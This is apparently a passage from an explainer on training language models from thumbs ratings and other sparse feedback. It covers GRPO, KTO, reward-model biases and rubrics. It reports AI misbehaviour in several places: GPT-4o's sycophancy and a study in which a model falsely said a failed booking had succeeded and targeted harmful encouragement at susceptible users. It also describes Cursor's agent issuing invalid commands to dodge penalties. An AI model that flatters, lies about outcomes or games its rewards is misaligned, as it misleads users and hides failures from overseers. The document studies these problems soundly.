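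The wrong figure is the best guess, though that guess would be mistaken a quarter of the time. But this diagnosis depends on the three rates, which a developer doesn't know. If few users checked the contract, the wrong figure might provoke only 10% of users and the length 30%. The chance of a thumbs-down would still be 40%, but the length would be the most likely cause. A developer can't distinguish these two situations from the overall rate of thumbs-downs.

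### What many ratings can recover

Developers can estimate the effect of a flaw by showing some users a version without it. Removing the flattery lowers the chance of a thumbs-down from 40.2% to 37.0%. The drop is smaller than 5 points because some users who minded the flattery would have pressed thumbs-down anyway, over the figure or the length.

Detecting such a small difference takes many ratings. If p₁ and p₂ are the thumbs-down rates of the two versions, the number of ratings needed for each is about

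n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the usual choices. They give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The last column of the table assumes that users rate 1% of the responses they see.

| Flaw removed | Thumbs-down rate falls from 40.2% to | Rated responses per version | Responses shown per version |
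|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 14.5% | 44 | 4,400 |
| Length | 33.5% | 820 | 82,000 |
| Flattery | 37.0% | 3,700 | 370,000 |

A few ratings can therefore be enough to detect a serious flaw, while a mild one takes many more. The order of repairs also matters, because the large flaw makes the small one harder to detect. Once the figure is right, removing the flattery lowers the rate of negative ratings from 14.5% to 10%, and about 830 ratings per version are enough to detect this drop.

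No number of ratings can separate flaws that always occur together. If every long summary is also flattering, the data show only the combined effect, (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855. The product is the same if length provokes 14.5% of users and flattery none, or the other way round.

Flaws that often occur together are more misleading, because one can look responsible for thumbs-downs that the other caused. Suppose the model adds compliments mainly to summaries of complicated contracts, which are also the ones it more often gets wrong. Of the summaries with a compliment, 60% contain a wrong figure, compared with 20% of those without. Leaving length aside and using the original rates, 22.1% of the summaries with a compliment get a thumbs-down, compared with 6% of the others. Removing the compliments would lower the first rate only to 18%, but a developer comparing the two groups might attribute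 the whole 16-point difference to flattery.

This is confounding, where part of a suspected cause's apparent effect comes from something else that varies with it, in this case the wrong figures. A developer who suspects this can limit the comparison to summaries with correct figures, where the compliment makes its true difference of 5 points. But someone then has to check every figure, and the method doesn't correct for confounders nobody has thought of.

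Randomization can show whether a flaw lowers ratings. If the product decides at random whether each user sees the compliment, then wrong figures, impatient users and slow servers will be about equally common in both groups. Any difference in ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the compliment. By randomizing each flaw separately, a developer can test all three on the same users and distinguish the effects of flaws that otherwise always occur together.

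The versions must differ only in the flaw. If the compliment is the sixth sentence, deleting it also shortens the summary, so a fair test would replace it with a neutral sentence.

The coin toss covers everyone who sees a summary, but only some of them rate it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that raters are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical use. If a compliment makes some pleased users more likely to leave a rating, the raters of the two versions are no longer comparable. Counting thumbs-downs per summary shown avoids this problem, but at a 1% rating rate, the flattery test would then need about 610,000 summaries per version instead of 370,000.

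Even a perfect experiment could establish only the average rates of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. For any particular thumbs-down on the original summary, the developer would still have only the probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.12.

### One score for every token

A training algorithm also has to divide the blame, and it works with much smaller pieces than a developer does. Written out token by token, a policy gradient update changes the model's parameters in the direction

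average over responses of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would raise the log of this probability fastest. Aₜ is the token's advantage, which makes the token more likely in future if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The formula has room for a different advantage for every token, but a single score per response doesn't supply them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method, samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and sets

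Aᵢ,ₜ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G,

where rᵢ is the score of response i. Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out that this advantage is constant within a response, since nothing on the right-hand side depends on t.

Suppose a model writes eight summaries of 300 tokens each. Four give the right notice period and score 1. The other four each contain one wrong token, "30" instead of "60", and score 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 gives every token in a correct summary an advantage of +0.5 and every token in a faulty one an advantage of −0.5. In each faulty summary, the update therefore penalizes the 299 harmless tokens as much as the wrong one.

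GRPO still works because much of this cancels out. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so an opening sentence that all eight summaries share receives no net push. Wording that only some of the summaries share may not cancel out. If three of the faulty summaries and one of the correct ones happen to end with the same compliment, the advantages of those four add up to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Training then makes the compliment less likely, although it had no effect on the score.

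Accidents like this even out over many samples because the model picks each token at random, given the text before it, much like a coin toss that assigns subjects to groups in an experiment. But the updates are noisy. As a crude estimate, suppose every token contributes equally to the size of the update, but the irrelevant tokens push in random directions. After n responses, the pushes from the decisive token add up to n, and those from the other 299 add up to about √(299n). The two totals become equal only after about 300 responses.

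Self-distillation can use free-text feedback to give each token its own advantage, but this per-token credit isn't necessarily accurate. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a programming answer in which the stock phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" received as much credit as the choices specific to the problem.

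### How reward models credit the wrong feature

GRPO needs a score for all eight summaries, but a user normally sees and rates only one, so a reward model usually has to supply the scores. Random sampling doesn't protect the reward model, because it learns from previously collected responses, in which good and bad features occur together for many reasons.

Length is the best-known example. Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two responses is longer, and annotators chose the longer one in 60% of pairs. The standard training loss is lowest when the model predicts this 60%, which it does by scoring the longer response ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. The annotators may not have cared about length, though, and may have wanted complete answers, which tend to be longer. A real reward model also reads the words, and it would not need length if it could recognize completeness perfectly. But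 completeness is harder to judge than length, so the model is likely to still reward length to some extent. The policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding content.

A reward model trained on thumbs could make the same mistake with the confounded summaries above. In its training data, 22.1% of the flattering summaries and 6% of the others would have a thumbs-down. Unless the model could check the notice periods, these data would favor penalizing compliments far more than users do.

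Preference comparisons remove part of the problem because the same person judges two responses to the same prompt, so neither a difficult contract nor a harsh rater can explain the choice. But the two responses usually differ in many ways. If a three-sentence summary with the right date beats a six-sentence one with the wrong date and a compliment, the choice doesn't show which difference decided it, and the reward model can credit any of them.

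*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) works with five such features that a program can count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, and words repeated from the prompt. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing reward models, for surface features that predict which responses count as good. In the safety section of the benchmark, the odds of one verdict over the other were 161 times as high for apologetic refusals as for other responses. In another section, length and formatting were the main features that distinguished rejected responses. But in the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. These results show that shortcuts exist in the data, but they don't establish that any particular reward model uses them.

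*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found statistically significant sycophancy (a tendency to favor responses that agree with the user) in all of them, though four newer models did much better than an older one.

The direction of a bias can vary with the task. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), standard reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions of mathematics problems. This comparison may be confounded, because it averages scores over different solutions, and the longer ones may belong to harder problems or contain more mistakes. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a cleaner test that varies only length. It shortens a response without changing its content, then checks whether a reward model still favors the longer version.

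A known bias can still be hard to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers correct a reward model for length alone, training pressure shifts to other features that go along with quality, such as agreement with the user or a confident tone. It also cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two methods for reducing the influence of length both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. People sometimes care about length, as the user who wanted three sentences about the contract did, so a correction that always treats length as irrelevant will sometimes be wrong too.

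## Training a model on ratings alone

The standard reward model learns from pairs of responses, so a developer who has only ratings needs another training method. Several such methods exist, and companies now use some of them on traffic from real users.

### Choosing among candidates with a classifier

The simplest method leaves the language model as it is. A developer trains a separate classifier on the rated responses to estimate the probability of a thumbs-up as

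P(thumbs-up | x, y) = σ(s(x, y)),

where s is a score that the classifier computes from the prompt x and the response y. Training minimises −log σ(s) for each response with a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(s)) for each one with a thumbs-down. When a user then asks for a contract summary, the model writes eight and the product shows the one with the highest score.

Some contracts will get more thumbs-downs whatever the model writes, perhaps because they contain bad news. This has little effect on the ranking because all eight candidates summarize the same contract, and anything that lowers their scores equally leaves their order unchanged.

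A classifier can also decide whether to show a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a filter that the programmer Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in 2022. The filter computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion.

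Reranking requires the model to write eight summaries for each one shown, and it doesn't improve the model. DIRECTOR, an earlier method, builds the classifier into the language model to guide the choice of each token. Most later work trains the language model directly on the ratings.

### KTO

The best-known way to do this is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for responses labelled only as desirable or undesirable. It adapts an idea from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses

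d(x, y) = ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the model it started from. The value is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. For each pair, DPO minimises −ln σ(β · d(winner) − β · d(loser)), so each response serves as the yardstick for the other.

A response with a thumbs-down has no partner to serve as a yardstick. KTO instead compares d with a reference point z₀, which is the average of d over the responses that the current policy would give. This average is the KL divergence from the RLHF objective. The loss for one rated response is

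- λ_D · [1 − σ(β(d − z₀))] after a thumbs-up, and
- λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − d))] after a thumbs-down.

Training therefore makes liked responses more likely and disliked ones less likely, relative to how far the policy has moved overall. Suppose each of the 300 tokens in a disliked summary becomes about 3.3% less likely. The whole summary is then about 22,000 times less likely, so d is −10. With β = 0.1, λ_U = 1 and z₀ still near 0, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.27. As in GRPO, the harmless sentences become less likely along with the wrong notice period.

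KTO's name comes from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and respond less and less to each further unit. The σ in the loss similarly flattens at both ends. If training has made a thumbs-up response much less likely, so that β(d − z₀) is −5, the slope of σ is less than 3% of its maximum and the response has little effect on the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled examples, such as accidental presses, but acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

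Computing z₀ exactly would require many samples from the policy, which is slow. To estimate it, KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages d over these pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative.

The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of the two ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With seven thumbs-ups for every three thumbs-downs and λ_D = 1, λ_U should be between about 1.6 and 2.3. The weights don't correct for which users chose to rate.

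In results from 2024, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it didn't use comparisons between responses. On one 7-billion-parameter model, switching from DPO to KTO raised the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 40.0% to 53.5%. On another model, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

These results show that binary labels can be enough with a suitable loss function. They are weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, because the researchers took the labels from comparison data, counting the preferred response in each pair as desirable and the other as undesirable. In a stricter test, they kept only one response per prompt, which left 28% of the data. An LLM judge preferred the KTO model's responses to reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for a DPO model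 trained on all the pairs. The margins of error are nearly 4 points each, so this looks like a tie, though the KTO model was trained on far less data. The researchers call for tests in deployed products.

Researchers have since adapted KTO to other settings. *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it to models that don't write from left to right. The second paper again gets much of its data by splitting pairs.

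*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a 2025 alternative called Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO). It treats d as the score of a thumbs-up classifier and trains with the classifier's loss, which provably keeps DPO's loss below a certain bound. The more d conflicts with an example's rating, the more that example affects training. This should help with difficult examples, but it also means that an accidental thumbs-down keeps affecting training. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a similar logarithmic loss within KTO, the GSM8K score dropped from 53.5% to 42.5%. Real users' ratings include both difficult examples and accidental ratings, so one benchmark isn't enough to determine which loss suits them.

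### Training on a live product

KTO can learn from a fixed store of old ratings, but some of those will be for responses the current model would no longer give. A company with a live product can release each new version to users, collect their reactions and train again.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Nobody does this in order to rate the model, but it provides the same kind of yes-or-no signal as a thumb, and Jain reports more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

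0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the policy gains from making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor trains on this reward with a policy gradient, and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore seem to have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. Accepts and rejects suit this task well because the model can learn when to show nothing without data on what was wrong with each rejected suggestion.

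Even a rejection can be ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's approach, records a rejection whenever the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the programmer is still reading a long suggestion.

Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error. The follow-up messages are free text, but classifying each one only as dissatisfied or not reduces it to a rating.

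Meta has used reactions in its chatbot as training feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a message would receive a heart emoji. They used a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and counted every message without a heart as negative. During training, the language model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. The classifier scored the responses to some prompts, and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored the rest.

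In a live test, the version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% gain is roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, while one user may leave many hearts.

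### The case for ratings

A user can rate a response with one tap, and a developer can count ratings without interpreting them. A rating also reflects how the user weighs the response's strengths against its flaws. Suppose an update corrects the notice periods in a model's summaries but makes the summaries longer. Users would probably mention both changes in comments, while the rate of thumbs-downs would show whether they were more satisfied on balance.

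The rate can also be compared over time, as long as the buttons, the users and their tasks stay roughly the same. An A/B test doesn't require them to stay the same, because both versions run at once. Comments are harder to compare. Fewer complaints about tone could mean that the tone improved, or that users were writing about a worse problem instead.

Ratings can also help a developer predict how users will respond to a model before its release. Han and colleagues ran ten versions of Meta's model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the classifier's average score with the change in hearts when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95. But none of these versions had been trained to earn hearts, and the classifier's scores are less reliable for a model trained to raise them.

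Hearts and thumbs also correlate with whether people come back. In Meta's data, a rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same rise in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. These figures control for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but they don't establish cause, because people who already like a product may be more likely both to press hearts and to return.

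### Who rates, and what

Meta's measured rate of about 0.1% of messages covers one positive reaction, the heart, in one product. On the paper-reviewing website discussed earlier, users disliked about 1% of comments. Rates this low make some experiments very large. If all ratings in a product were as rare as Meta's hearts, the test for removing flattery from the contract summary would need 3.7 million summaries per version.

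The responses people rate are also unrepresentative. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where the user was bonding with the chatbot. Users often pressed a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Since the classifier treats every missing heart as a negative example, it learns when people press hearts as well as what they like. A correct answer to a tax question may score badly because people rarely press hearts in conversations about tax.

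The classifier also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Praise in users' own words has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues compared prompts that led to positive feedback in the user's next message with randomly chosen prompts, taking 1,000 of each from two public collections of conversations. In both collections, an automatic toxicity detector rated the prompts that drew praise as slightly more toxic. The researchers read a selection and found that users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, a collection gathered mainly for comparing models, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training and praised the model to encourage it.

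The difference is small, and a language model classified the feedback. On hand-labelled conversations, it correctly distinguished positive, negative and absent feedback only about 55% of the time, and such errors could hide part of a real difference. The pattern also varied with the users. In WildChat, where people more often brought everyday tasks, the prompts that drew praise were the best written on average. Promoting every praised response would therefore reinforce both good work and compliance that a developer wants to prevent.

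### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

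OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI trains its models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) added that this update had introduced an extra reward based on those ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

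An extra reward based on thumbs ratings can favor flattery. As a made-up example, suppose flattery lowers a response's score on the main signal by 0.2 and raises its predicted thumbs rating by 0.5. If the total reward is the main score plus w times the predicted thumbs rating, flattery raises the total when w is greater than 0.4. OpenAI has not published its actual numbers.

OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so it's impossible to tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

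Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The test was a weak check on the new reward because it also used thumbs ratings, so a bias in what users approve of would affect both. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

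OpenAI said it would add evaluations of sycophancy to its release process and let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase, rely more on hands-on testing, and give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

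### Training on simulated approval

A few months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on user approval could do in bad conditions, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they labelled the best-received conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-received as thumbs-down, trained the model on those labels with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model.

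The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. In the other two, users asked for advice about risky choices or asked questions about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged harmful behavior and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

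In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly show the harm, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the trained models' behavior.

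Two remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, made little difference in the therapy conversations. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. After this filtering, the model in the booking task stopped lying about the ticket, but it more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

These experiments show that such behavior can develop, but not how often it would with real people. Williams and colleagues call the risky-choices setting unrealistic. Training on real users' feedback has since produced milder versions of the effect. In Han and colleagues' live test, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% in the baseline to 2.8% in the version trained to favor hearts most strongly. That version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. Its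 average helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version.

Jackson and colleagues found two ways that Composer, Cursor's coding agent, had learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor then began counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits.

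### Missing reasons and mistaken approval

To see how much of this comes from missing reasons, imagine that every user had honestly explained each rating when they gave it.

Explanations would probably have prevented much of the trouble with goodbyes. Many users who put a heart on a farewell were presumably pleased with the conversation before it, and a comment such as "thanks, that recipe was perfect" would have made clear that they liked the recipe. Instead, the training rewarded the farewell because it happened to accompany a good conversation, much as reward models pick up spurious features.

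In the failed booking, by contrast, a user who believes the flight is booked would write "Great, thanks for booking it", which is specific and sincere but mistaken. The error is in the server's log, where a developer can find it without asking anyone.

In the therapy conversations, a written explanation could make the problem worse. A user who writes "thank you for not judging me, I'll go ahead" identifies exactly what they approved of, and a method that trains on the text might reinforce that behavior faster than a thumbs-up would. The same is true when people praise a model for complying with an improper request. Composer's broken commands came from a fault in how Cursor assembled its data, not from ratings or comments.

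The GPT-4o update probably combined the first and third problems. Some users may have pressed thumbs-up for a useful answer that happened to flatter them, and others because they enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI's posts don't give the number in each group. Users' explanations would help separate the two groups, but the developer would still have to decide not to count approval from those who enjoyed the flattery.

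That decision needs evidence from outside the rating and its explanation, such as logs, later outcomes or people who weren't being flattered. Before the launch, OpenAI had some of this evidence in its expert testers' comments, but it gave more weight to users' approval.

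## Reason menus, aspect scores and marked passages

A product can ask users for more than a thumbs up or down without asking them to write anything. It can offer a seven-point scale, a menu of reasons, or a way to highlight part of the response. For the contract summary, a user might give 3 out of 7, tick "factually wrong" or highlight "30 days", but none of these supplies the right notice period. The score takes hardly longer than a thumbs down but only shows how bad the response was. The tick shows the kind of flaw and the highlight shows where it is, but the user has to read a list or find the words.

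### Scores and comparisons

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether scores and preference comparisons lead to the same verdicts. Annotators scored responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. Annotators also compared the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie. The verdicts from the two methods matched on only 40.6% of 500 pairs. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator, they matched on 42% of 42,000 pairs.

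Most of the disagreement involved ties. In 45% of the human-judged pairs, one method gave a winner and the other a tie, while in 14% the two methods gave opposite winners. The format may not explain much of this disagreement, because people also disagree when they use the same format. If a tie against a winner counts as half a match, a single annotator's comparisons matched the combined view of three others 62.7% of the time, and scores matched comparisons 63.1% of the time.

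Which reward model looked better depended on whether people evaluated responses by comparing them or by scoring them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then had each pick the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions. People judged these picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, the picks of the model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those of the model trained on scores and 33.9% for random picks. When people scored responses, the model trained on scores did better, improving on random picks by 5 points, while the model trained on comparisons improved on them by 4.3.

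A difference of 0.7 points on 553 instructions could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that the ranking really reversed. But a lead of almost six points in one format disappeared in the other, so a developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may overestimate the improvement. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update carried the same risk.

### A reward for each kind of error

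Fine-grained RLHF is the best-known attempt to train on both which aspect of an answer is faulty and where the fault occurs. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers check answers to factual questions against Wikipedia passages. The workers highlighted each faulty span and labelled it irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable or incoherent. They also noted missing information and rewrote the answer.

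Two workers seldom highlighted exactly the same words. They did agree on 92% of sentences about whether the sentence contained a factual error, and on 83% of sub-sentences (the stretches between commas or semicolons) about whether there was irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to judge facts sentence by sentence and another to judge relevance by sub-sentence. A third scored the completeness of the whole answer. The reward for token t combines them:

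rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t ends segment j of type k] · wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β ln [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

Rₖ(x, y, j) is reward model k's score for segment j, and wₖ is that model's weight. The bracket equals 1 at the last token of the segment and 0 everywhere else. The final term is RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied at each token.

For facts, the verdict on each sentence is +1 or −1, and its weight was 0.5. In the contract summary, the sentence with the wrong notice period would get −0.5 and each of the other five +0.5. The training algorithm also applies each reward to the tokens before it, with less weight the further back they are, but never to the tokens after it. The −0.5 therefore doesn't count against the sentences after the error, whereas a single low score for the whole summary would count equally against every token.

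In a separate experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of showing where the toxicity occurs. They trained two versions of GPT-2 with the same toxicity detector. One version received a single reward of 1 minus the toxicity of its full response. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. These sentence rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so their total differs from the single reward only by a constant. Average worst-case toxicity was 0.192 before training and fell to 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The researchers tuned some settings separately for each version, which might account for part of the gap.

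The results for question answering are less clear. The fine-grained model made fewer factual errors than a model trained on preference comparisons. On 200 test questions, evaluators found its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred its answer in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, or 61 answers against 49, a difference that could be due to chance.

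Paid workers spent about six minutes per question, whether they marked errors in one answer or compared four answers in all six pairings. But the researchers had picked these 15 workers from about 70 applicants, and few people who wanted a contract summarized would spend six minutes marking up the summary. The method also relied on corrections: to train the completeness model, the researchers used the workers' rewritten answers to work out which responses left out more.

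Developers who use a separate reward for each aspect also have to decide how much weight to give each one, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down already reflects how much each flaw matters to the user. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer grew from 75 to 110 tokens, and the share of sentences that their fact model classified as correct rose from 76% to 86%. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages.

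### Labels for each step

Mathematical solutions divide into steps, and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing that checking each step independently improves mathematical reasoning. In that 2023 work, people judged about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores every step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. The step labels gave clearly better results, and the resulting system solved 78% of a representative sample of problems from MATH, then a demanding benchmark.

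A simple way to score a whole solution is to multiply the probabilities that its steps are correct. If nine steps each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.10, the solution scores about 0.09, and a reader can see from the step probabilities that the tenth step lowered the score.

Labelling steps by hand requires people who can follow the mathematics, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes it as costly and hard to scale. The paper also describes a common substitute, in which a model completes the solution several times from each step. The share of completions that reach the right answer indicates whether the reasoning so far is sound. If six of eight completions succeed from the third step and none from the fourth, the fourth probably contains the mistake. This method requires a known final answer but doesn't need people to judge the steps.

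Later results have been mixed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in the standard benchmarks, and do worse than a general language model asked to criticize each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. To avoid this, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with checks a program can run.

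Step labels are also used outside mathematics, and some now include features of other kinds of feedback. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a biological laboratory protocol, adds an error type, and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. In *STRIDE* (2026), the verifier writes an analysis of each step before marking it correct or incorrect.

### Rubrics

Much of the recent work on aspects uses rubrics, which are checklists of what a good response should contain or avoid. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt with the help of a reference answer. An LLM judge then checks a response against them, and the reward is

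r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for the contract summary might give the right notice period a weight of 1.0, the three-sentence limit 0.7 and the absence of flattery 0.3, which are the paper's weights for essential, important and optional criteria. The original summary scores 0. With the notice period corrected it scores 0.5, and with the length corrected as well, 0.85.

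The researchers tested several rewards on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote detailed rubrics.

| What the judge had when scoring during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
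| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric written without one raised the score by about 8 points, and using a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favor models trained on them, but Gunjal and colleagues also found gains of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, without using the formula. This did better overall than adding up separate verdicts, so the rubric seems to have helped mainly by showing the judge what to look for. Both methods produce one score for the whole response, so the algorithm still has to determine which tokens contributed to it.

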